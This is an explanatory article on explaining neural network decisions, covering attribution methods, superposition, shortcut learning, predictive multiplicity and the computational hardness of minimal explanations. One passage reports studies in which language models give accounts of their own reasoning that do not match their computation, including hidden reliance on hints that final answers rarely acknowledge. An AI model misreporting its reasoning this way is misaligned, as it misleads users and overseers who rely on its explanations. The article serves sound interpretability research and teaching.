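# Explaining deep learning decisions and tracing them to training data

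## What a trained network does and what it means to explain a decision

Deep learning is a way of making software by fitting a very large mathematical function, called a neural network, to examples. Such networks label images, score loan applications and write text, and their outputs become decisions once a person or another program acts on them. Explainable AI, or interpretability, is the field that studies how to give reasons for those outputs. This is difficult because anyone who has a trained network can run it, copy it and print every number in it, but those numbers do not include a reason for any particular output.

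### From a credit score to a network

Some rules do explain themselves. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three inputs: yearly income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and the number of recently missed payments. With made-up weights, the rule might be:

score = 40 + 5 × income − 4 × debt − 12 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who reaches 50. An applicant who earns $60,000, owes $20,000 and has missed two payments gets 40 + 30 − 8 − 24 = 38, and the lender refuses. The sum explains the refusal, since it shows that income added 30 points, debt took away 8 and the missed payments took away 24. Without the missed payments, the score would have been 62. Each term is independent of the others, so a missed payment subtracts 12 points for every applicant, and a reader who understands the rule can apply it to all of them.

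A neural network gives up that last property. Its basic part is a unit, or neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a non-linear step, a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice turns any negative number into zero. Units sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Here is a tiny network for the same lender:

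A = max(0, income − 2 × debt)

B = max(0, debt + missed payments − 3)

score = 40 + 6 × A − 15 × B

For the same applicant, A is 2 and B is 1, so the score is 37 and the lender again refuses. With one missed payment instead of two, B drops to zero and the score rises to 52, enough for approval. With no missed payments, the score is still 52, so only the second missed payment lowers it. For an applicant with the same income and no debt, even two missed payments don't lower the score. The effect of a missed payment now depends on the applicant and on which numbers of missed payments are compared.

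The non-linear steps cause this, but they also make a network powerful. Without them, any stack of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, so the network would be another linear score. The non-linear steps let later layers build on earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers respond to edges and simple shapes and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

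### How training sets the numbers

The weights and constants in both rules are parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training usually starts from random values and needs a measure of how wrong the current values are, called the loss. For a network that predicts the next word of a text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.25 for the right word gives a loss of about 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

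The gradient supplies the direction of the correction. It is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes slightly. If raising one weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, that weight's entry in the list is 2. The training program then moves every parameter a small step against its entry:

new value = old value − step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.01, the weight in question falls by 0.02. The program does this for all parameters at once, using a batch of examples, then takes the next batch and repeats the correction many thousands of times. Current systems use more elaborate versions of the step, but the gradient of the loss still drives it. (Researchers use the word gradient, too, for the rates at which an output changes as each input changes slightly.)

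People choose the network's layout, the loss and the examples, and they write the training program, but the training itself produces the rule. The rule is statistical in the sense that a pattern enters the parameters because it lowered the loss on the examples. If postcodes correlate with defaults in the lender's records, training will tend to give postcodes some weight, whether or not a postcode is a sensible ground for refusing a loan. Researchers call a pattern a shortcut when it predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the intended reason for it.

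A lender could also fit the linear score to past loans, and it would then be just as statistical. But the score has only four numbers, so a sceptical loan officer could easily examine all of them.

### Training stages and current sizes

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, are trained in stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Post-training then adjusts the network using chosen examples, preferences or rewards.

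*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents each training stage for a family of six open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters in 61 layers. It was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. About 10 trillion of these tokens were synthetic, meaning that models had generated or rewritten the text. A middle stage continued the same training task on about 1.9 trillion tokens that were selected more carefully.

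For post-training, the team made five specialist versions of the model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each version attempted tasks, an automatic checker scored the results, and training adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The team merged the five separately trained sets of parameters into one model, then trained it on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. So a behavior of the finished model may come from a web page, a model's rewrite of a web page, a demonstration or a reward.

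Other recent models are larger. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the bigger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both of these and K2-Horizon are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and select different ones from token to token. The DeepSeek model uses about 49 billion parameters per token, and K2-Horizon uses about 23 billion.

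Post-training accounts for a small part of the training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists the token counts for the 7-billion-parameter model in the open Olmo 3 family: 5.93 trillion in pretraining, 150 billion in the middle stage and 45 billion in post-training. Post-training is less than 1% of that total, but token counts are a poor guide to influence, because developers use post-training to change how a model responds.

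The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on trillions of tokens. A person reading five tokens a second without a break would need about 96,000 years to get through them. The training program cut this data into about 1.8 billion sequences of about 8,000 tokens each.

### Three meanings of "why"

"Why did the tiny network refuse the applicant?" can be a question about the input, the computation or the training data, and a complete answer to one does not answer the other two. If it is about the input, the answer is that debt and missed payments pulled the score down. If it is about the computation, the answer is that unit B rose above zero because debt and missed payments together exceeded 3. If it is about the training data, the answer would identify which past borrowers, with which records of default, led training to build a unit like B and give it a weight of −15.

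Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, put feature, component and data attribution into one notation. For a given output, feature attribution scores each part of the input, component attribution scores each internal part of the network, and data attribution scores each training example. They argue that the methods share most of their mathematics and differ mainly in what they score. This is persuasive as a claim about techniques, but the experiments behind the scores are far less alike. A researcher can test an input or a unit in the network by changing it and running the network again. Testing a training example directly requires training the network again without it and measuring the change in the output, which is called the leave-one-out effect. Covering the pretraining sequences alone for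 the K2-Horizon model would take 1.8 billion training runs.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, defines attribution as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature, and separates this from the causal question of what would happen if somebody intervened on a feature. For example, an attribution may correctly show how much debt lowered an applicant's score in the network's calculation, but it doesn't predict what paying off the debt would do. The applicant might fall behind on other bills while paying it off quickly, and so change two inputs instead of one.

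### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

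An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that looked better, catch more errors and perform better, even though the highlights did not reflect how the model decided. Human judges cannot determine whether an explanation is faithful by rating it, because a person who could see that it matched the computation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

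Language models make the problem acute because they produce fluent explanations of their own answers on request. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

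How common this is depends on the model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and added hints such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the working acknowledged it in between 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what most users read. These percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

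*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to expect such gaps. A language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how that process ran, and asking for an explanation can change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the usual test, which deletes the words that an explanation cites and checks whether the output changes, because language models sometimes still predict the sentiment of a text after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed. They would rather ask whether an explanation helps people to act well, but they concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, so the question of faithfulness remains.

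All such tests rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the computation leaves something out. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that one can always give a complete account by printing all of a network's weights and the outputs of all its units. That account is perfectly faithful, but nobody can use it for any network of interesting size.

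### Explaining, detecting bias and debugging

How much a useful explanation can leave out depends on its purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know why and what would have changed the decision, and in some places has a legal right to an explanation. The question is mostly about inputs, and the answer must be faithful because the applicant may rearrange their finances around it. The standard can be lower when less is at stake. Sheh and Monteath would accept a merely plausible answer from a service robot whose user wonders about a surprising movement, but not in an accident investigation or a check on legal compliance.

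Bias is a pattern across many decisions, so an explanation of a single decision cannot establish it. Every refusal might have a faithful explanation that mentions only debt and missed payments, while the network refuses one group far more often than another group that repays equally well. Detecting this requires comparing outcomes between groups. Attribution is then useful for finding which inputs account for the difference and which training data caused it.

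An engineer debugging an error needs to find a cause that someone can change. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that influenced the decision may show that the network responded to the shell, which helps identify the problem but not fix it. To fix it, the engineer has to find out how training led the network to associate the shell's texture with weapons. The answer may also indicate what else the system will mistake for a weapon.

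## Why a network's weights do not show its reasons

The engineer investigating the misread turtle can print every weight in the network, but the weights alone don't show why the network misread it. Even in the lender's network, which has just two inputs and two units, a missed payment can have opposite effects for different applicants.

### One input with two opposite effects

Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z), the non-linear step in the lender's network, and take:

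h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

If each input is either 0 or 1, there are four cases.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x2 is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x2 is 1. Statisticians call this an interaction between the inputs. No single weight can describe x1's effect, because it would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

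Averaging x1's effect over the two cases does not solve the problem, because the average is zero, the same as for an irrelevant input. If the inputs change one at a time from (0, 0) to (1, 1), whichever changes first gets +1 and the other gets −1. Shapley values, a scoring method covered in the next section, average over the two orders and give both inputs zero.

The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. Doubling both weights inside h1 doubles h1, and halving h1's output weight cancels the change. The new network gives the same output for every input, but ranking its weights by size would give a different order.

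### A patchwork of linear rules

The output of this network depends only on the sum x1 + x2. It is 0 while the sum is negative, rises in step with the sum until the sum reaches 1, and then falls at the same rate. The network is linear on each of these stretches, so an explanation based on one stretch's linear rule is exact there but can fail a short distance away. The output is 0.9 at both (0.5, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6), but raising x1 slightly increases the output at the first point and decreases it at the second. Two loan applicants at these points would have the same score and nearly the same records, but would need opposite advice about whether to raise x1.

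Adding layers can multiply the number of linear pieces in a network's output. Suppose an engineer doubles the output and feeds it, in place of x1 + x2, into a second copy of the same two units. As the original sum goes from 0 to 2, the final output rises and falls twice, which makes four linear pieces instead of two. Each further copy doubles the number, so 20 copies, with 40 units in total, produce 1,048,576 pieces. Networks trained on real data need not be nearly this jagged, but a few dozen units can hold more local rules than anyone could read. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, which replace the sharp corners with gradual curves, but a local rule still doesn't hold everywhere.

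Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, work out what curvature costs an explanation. They consider attribution methods that meet three popular requirements. The scores must add up to the change in output from a baseline (a chosen reference input), an input that never affects the output must get zero, and the scores for a sum of two models must be the sums of their separate scores. For a linear model, only one answer meets all three: each weight times the input's distance from the baseline. For a smoothly curved model whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, there is also a remainder, whose size is at most

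L × d × M / 2

where d is the number of inputs, M is the model's greatest curvature and L measures how strongly the attribution method responds to changes in the model. A linear model has M = 0, so the remainder vanishes. The bound is little comfort for a ReLU network, since any smooth curve that follows a crease closely has to bend very sharply there. Taimeskhanov and Garreau add that researchers still have no agreed definition of a correct attribution.

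### Concepts that share neurons

Examining neurons instead of weights may not reveal one neuron for "shell" and another for "weapon", because neurons and concepts do not match one to one. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, but others respond to several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a typical example, a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A single concept may also be a pattern of activity across many neurons.

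The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show how a single number can represent two concepts. Let f1 be 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, let f2 be 1 if it mentions a dog and 0 otherwise, and store only h = f1 − f2. A later layer can recover the first concept as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This works unless the text is in French and also mentions a dog, in which case the two concepts cancel and h is 0.

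If each concept independently appears in 1% of texts, both appear in one text in 10,000. The ReLU readout then recovers about 99% of the variance in each concept. The best linear readout recovers only 50%, however rare the concepts are. A researcher who used a linear readout could therefore conclude that half the information was missing from the layer, even though the next layer had nearly all of it.

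The trick depends on concepts rarely being active together. Shi and colleagues also fit three concepts into two neurons by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. Any one concept can be read exactly when it is active alone, but if all three are equally active, their contributions sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from all three being absent.

Small networks do learn such arrangements, but this does not establish that superposition explains most polysemantic neurons in large ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, and point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. In a simple example from Shi and colleagues, two concepts lie on perpendicular directions, and rotating these by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond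 to both concepts, even though the directions are still perpendicular. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

Similar caution applies to naming a neuron after the examples that activate it most, as researchers often do. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

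Neurons, attention heads (the components that move information between words) and whole layers are convenient divisions for engineers, but they do not always match separate computations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's parameters are mathematically one long list with no obvious division into parts. They split the weights of a language model into learned pieces, and the pieces in its attention layers typically spanned several heads. The model had 67 million parameters, far fewer than current models. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section explains, try to separate overlapping concepts in a layer's activity instead of its weights.

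### Patterns that predict for the wrong reason

Suppose all of this were solved and the engineer could read the network's rule. The rule might still rest on a shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes that idea precise by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the right answer that the core part does not, but this extra information disappears once the model is in use. A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on the spurious part anyway.

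Training can settle on a shortcut even when the core feature is available. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that when a shortcut fits most examples confidently, the loss on them flattens, leaving little gradient to move the network towards anything better. In a yes-or-no network trained with the logarithmic loss, an example's loss changes with the network's score at a rate of 1 minus the probability given to the right answer. If a shortcut raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.99, the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.01, a fiftieth of its former value. The few examples that contradict the shortcut still produce large gradients, but the network can fit them by memorising them.

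Shortcuts occur in many kinds of data. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words, clinical habits recorded in medical data, and demographic attributes such as race. In a common language test, models judge whether a statement follows from a passage. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models given only the statement still did far better than chance. The wording of the statements gave away the answers, so a high score on the full test did not show that a model had compared the two texts.

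Models do not always learn a shortcut planted in their training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) describes sound classifiers trained on recordings that paired a target sound with a background sound. A model that has learned this shortcut should find more of the target sounds when the background is present. The models did so for applause with laughter, birdsong with wind, cars with male speech and liquids with female speech, but not for dogs with a ticking clock.

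Average accuracy can hide a network's reliance on a spurious pattern. If one group makes up 95% of the test data, a model that is right on 99% of that group and 40% of the rest scores 96% overall. Engineers usually can't fix the fault by replacing one layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data, and traces the damage to the whole network. The early layers mostly added the spurious pattern, while the later layers mostly lost the intended one.

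### Many models with the same accuracy

Even without a shortcut, the data may fit more than one rule. Suppose the training set held only the first three rows of the table above. The two-unit network fits them perfectly, but so do the sum x1 + x2 and the larger of x1 and x2. For the missing case (1, 1), the three rules give 0, 2 and 1. Researchers call this lack of a unique rule underspecification, and they call the resulting disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. The set of models whose loss is within a small margin of the best is a Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film about credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

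Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested how much chance alone makes similarly accurate networks disagree. They trained pools of 100 networks while varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training batches, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Three of their datasets were tables and two were image collections. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, yet those networks disagreed on more inputs. This is striking because the team counted an input as disputed if any two networks differed on it, so a smaller set had fewer chances to disagree.

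Apicella and colleagues also compared the features that four attribution methods ranked highest in pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same input. On tabular data, pairs with different starting weights generally shared the fewest top-ranked features. On images, the source of randomness made less difference. Attribution scores are only indirect evidence of what a network relies on, as the team acknowledges, but networks that gave the same answer did not always appear to rely on the same features.

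A lender's explanation for refusing a loan may be entirely faithful to its network, even though another run of the same training program would have approved the loan. This problem differs from the usual complaint about opacity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) connects such cases to what earlier legal and technical work called a crisis of justifiability. It also cites evidence that disagreement between models is concentrated near the line between approval and refusal and disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

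The severity of the problem depends on the models. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied scores that predict whether released prisoners will return to prison. They found that many models with different weights but similar accuracy could agree on individuals far more often than in the theoretical worst case. Their models were linear, with non-negative integer weights. The result is reassuring for simple scores but is weak evidence about deep networks, which can differ in many more ways.

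### Why the shortest guaranteed explanation is hard to find

Perhaps an explanation need not describe the whole rule. It could just name the facts that settle the decision. A set of input features is a sufficient explanation if, with those features fixed, no permitted change to the others alters the decision. A minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest such set. (Some researchers use "minimal" for a weaker property, that no feature can be dropped from the set, although a different and smaller set may exist.)

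The lender's network from the previous section refused an applicant with an income of $60,000, a debt of $20,000 and two missed payments. If incomes range up to $80,000, the debt and the missed payments are together sufficient for refusal, because even the highest income brings the score only to 49, one point short of approval. None of the three facts is sufficient alone, so the minimal explanation is "a debt of $20,000 and two missed payments". Unlike an attribution score, this explanation guarantees that the network would refuse any applicant with the same debt and missed payments, whatever their income within that range.

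Checking three features by hand is easy. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible sets, and testing each set against every combination of values for the remaining features would take about 206 trillion checks. Faster methods exist, but they are limited in the worst case because deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general neural networks.

In the better-known class NP, a solution may be hard to find but is quick to check, as with a jigsaw puzzle. A problem in Σ₂ᵖ is to decide whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a set of features, and the responses are all the ways to fill in the remaining features. Checking a proposed set means making sure that no response defeats it, which can itself be a hard search. A Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᵖ, and an algorithm that always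 solved it quickly would disprove a central assumption of complexity theory.

Interactions between features are a likely reason that minimal explanations are hard to find. If every feature contributes separately, a computer can find a minimal explanation with a number of solver calls that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models that are sums of small networks, each of which combines at most a fixed number of features. They prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again for some fixed number, however many features the model has in total. They don't identify that number, so the theorem leaves open whether combining pairs of features is enough to make the problem this hard.

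Their proof builds a model from a logical rule that answers yes if any one of several conditions holds. One small network per condition outputs 1 when that condition is met, and the model answers yes when the sum is above a half. The smallest explanation of a yes is then the smallest set of facts that guarantees the rule, a problem already known to be hard. (As printed, the proof requires one condition to be short and also to mention every feature, which would allow only a handful of features. This looks repairable, since a sum of single-feature terms with a suitable threshold can replace that condition.)

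Refaeli and colleagues also give two ways round the obstacle:

- The interactions may divide the features into small, separate clusters. The search then splits up by cluster and still returns a true minimal explanation.
- The user may accept a stricter test, in which each small network can assume its own values for the features left free, even if two networks assume different values for the same feature. Any set that passes is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

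In both cases the number of solver calls grows in proportion to the size of the model, though each call can be slow. The team tested the clustered version on nine tabular datasets, requiring only that the decision stay the same under small changes to the free features. On all nine, this version found smaller explanations on average than two simpler searches did. On a German credit dataset, it used 31.3% of the features and took 3.6 minutes per decision, while the better of the simpler searches used 54.8% and took 27 minutes. The solvers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art networks.

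Some explanations of a network are still feasible. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and only explanations that are both guaranteed and as short as possible. Quick methods give up one or both of those properties.

### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that courts, hospitals and lenders should make serious decisions with models that are interpretable by design, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation added later can be wrong wherever it is simpler than the network. An interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation. A person who is refused can check the calculation, and an auditor can object to a particular term before anyone uses the model.

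Additive models are the main example. They have the form

output = constant + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + …

where each g is a curve that a person can plot and inspect. A neural additive model uses a small network to learn each curve. This allows much more than a straight-line effect, but it still excludes interactions. Fitted to the four rows of the table at the start of this section, the best additive model outputs 0.5 every time.

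How much this objection about lost accuracy matters depends on the data. In the risk-assessment study, Singh and Castillo compared their readable scores with RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Their risk scores were significantly more accurate, had smaller gaps in error rates between groups, and were sure to fall when a prisoner made progress in rehabilitation. But RisCanvi is also a linear model, a logistic regression, and its training set is about a seventeenth the size of theirs. The study is therefore good evidence that a readable model can be improved, but not that it can match a deep network.

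Letting some features interact recovers part of the lost accuracy. On a bike-rental dataset, Refaeli and colleagues raised the number of features that could interact from two to four, and their accuracy score rose from 0.916 to 0.930. They also trained an ordinary deep network, detected its important interactions and fitted an additive model to those alone. This model was nearly as accurate as the original network. However, their method for finding minimal explanations solved every case with two or three interacting features but had much more difficulty with four. For tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, this still seems a reasonable compromise, and Rudin's case is strong there.

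It is much weaker for text and images. A column headed "debt" means the same thing for every applicant, but the pixel in row 40 may show a shell in one picture and sky in the next, so a separate curve for each pixel would be useless. The model has to build its own concepts from combinations of pixels or words, and then those concepts need explaining. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to make them more legible from the start, for instance by limiting how many weights or neurons can take part in a computation. (Another approach, covered later, is to build language models whose outputs can be traced to training data.)

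Such limits need not reduce accuracy. In a 2026 experiment reported by Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues split neurons into a larger number of sparser ones without adding active weights. This made neurons less polysemantic on logic tasks and improved accuracy on both logic and image tasks. However, random splits worked nearly as well, and the resulting networks are still far more complex than a score that an applicant could check by hand.

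## Assigning a decision to its inputs

Plotting a separate curve for every pixel isn't useful, so people working with image and language networks usually explain one decision at a time using feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to the decision. For an image, the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map, in which brighter pixels have higher scores. The main methods can disagree even for a function of two inputs, and these small cases explain much of the trouble in larger experiments.

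### The plain gradient

The simplest method treats the network as linear near the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the score for a class, such as "dog", around a given image as

score ≈ w · image + b

where w is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. A large entry in w marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a lot. A colour image has three entries per pixel, and they kept the largest in absolute value. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds every entry in a single backward pass through the network, so a map costs only a few times as much as a prediction.

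The maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them, with some extra image processing, to draw boxes around objects, although their network had been trained only on image labels. Their error rate in a 2013 contest was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which had been trained on labelled object positions as well as image labels.

But a gradient describes only very small changes. Take

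f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

at the point (1, 1). The inputs sum to 2, well above the cap, so a slight change to either has no effect and the gradient is 0 for both. Deleting one input, by setting it to 0, doesn't change the output either, because the other is enough to reach the cap. Yet the output is 1 here and 0 when both inputs are 0, so the inputs clearly matter. Researchers call this saturation, and a network's score can flatten out in the same way once the evidence for a class is strong.

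### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round the flat region by starting somewhere else. They choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the actual input x. The score for input i is

(xi − xi′) × the average of ∂f/∂xi along the line

where ∂f/∂xi is the gradient's entry for that input. In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through points of the form (α, α). Each input's gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the sum hits the cap, and 0 from there on. The average is 0.5, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.5.

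The scores always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the average by taking the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of this difference, which users can check by adding up the scores. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 points.

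The scores depend on the baseline. For f = x1 × x2 at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each input a score of 0.5, but the baseline (1, 0) gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 in both cases. In the second baseline, x1 already has its final value, so it gets no credit, even though the product would be zero if x1 were zero.

For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and a score near zero. A black image often meets both conditions, but integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so every black pixel gets zero. Even if a network recognised crows by their blackness, the crow's black pixels would get no credit.

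### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. Switch the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

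The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For min(1, x1 + x2), whichever input comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5.

The lender's network from the first section gives a less symmetrical case. It gave 37 points to the applicant with a debt of $20,000 and two missed payments. The baseline is someone with the same income, no debt and no missed payments, whom the network scores at 76. If debt changes first, it lowers the score by 24, and the missed payments then lower it by 15. If the missed payments change first, they have no effect, and the debt then lowers the score by 39. The Shapley values are therefore −31.5 for debt and −7.5 for missed payments. Compared instead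 with someone who has the same debt and no missed payments, the applicant loses 15 points, all because of the missed payments. Debt looks about four times as important as missed payments under the first baseline but irrelevant under the second.

Integrated gradients gives the same numbers as Shapley values for this applicant, but the two methods can differ. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x1, the smaller input, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer integrated gradients, their own method, for other reasons, but concede that choosing between these two answers is somewhat subjective.

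The exact calculation covers every possible set of inputs, and the number of sets doubles with each added input, so fifteen inputs have 32,768 sets. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and adding them one at a time in just one order takes 10,000 predictions.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made Shapley values practical with a family of approximations called SHAP. It also proved that, among methods whose scores add up to the output, only Shapley values satisfy two conditions: a missing input gets a score of zero, and an input's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs.

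Their general method, Kernel SHAP, runs the network on a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. A set of size s gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With 15 inputs, a set that contains a single input gets about 1,700 times as much weight as a set of seven. If the regression used every set, its coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values.

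Handling the inputs outside the set is harder, since most networks can't run with values missing. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the network's expected output given the known inputs, but in practice they usually draw the remaining values as if the inputs were independent. Suppose a model reads only x1, and x2 is always a copy of x1. The definition splits the credit equally between them, because knowing x2 reveals x1, while the approximation gives x2 no credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, so two analysts can report different SHAP values for the same decision.

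### LIME's local linear model

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the network's gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Make thousands of copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
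2. Run the network on every copy and record its output.
3. Weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weights fall.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using at most a chosen number of parts, and report its coefficients.

For min(1, x1 + x2), there are only four copies: the original, two with one input removed and one with both removed. If all four have equal weight, the best linear fit gives each input 0.5. With weights of 1 for the original, 0.5 for each copy missing one input and 0.1 for the empty copy, each input gets 0.2. Both scores approach zero as the empty copy's weight does. The choice of σ can move LIME's scores from the Shapley values to the plain gradient, and the data don't determine which σ is right.

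In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one decision of a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one decision of a large image network. To test its faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to readable models that used at most ten words per decision, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but a deep network may have no accurate linear approximation even close to the input. LIME can also only explain a decision in terms of the parts it removes. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", removing patches of the image will not reveal that the color is the reason.

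### Image regions and tokens

For images, SHAP and LIME usually score patches instead of pixels, which reduces the number of inputs from tens of thousands to perhaps a hundred. The gradient methods can score every pixel, but people tend to read the resulting maps by region.

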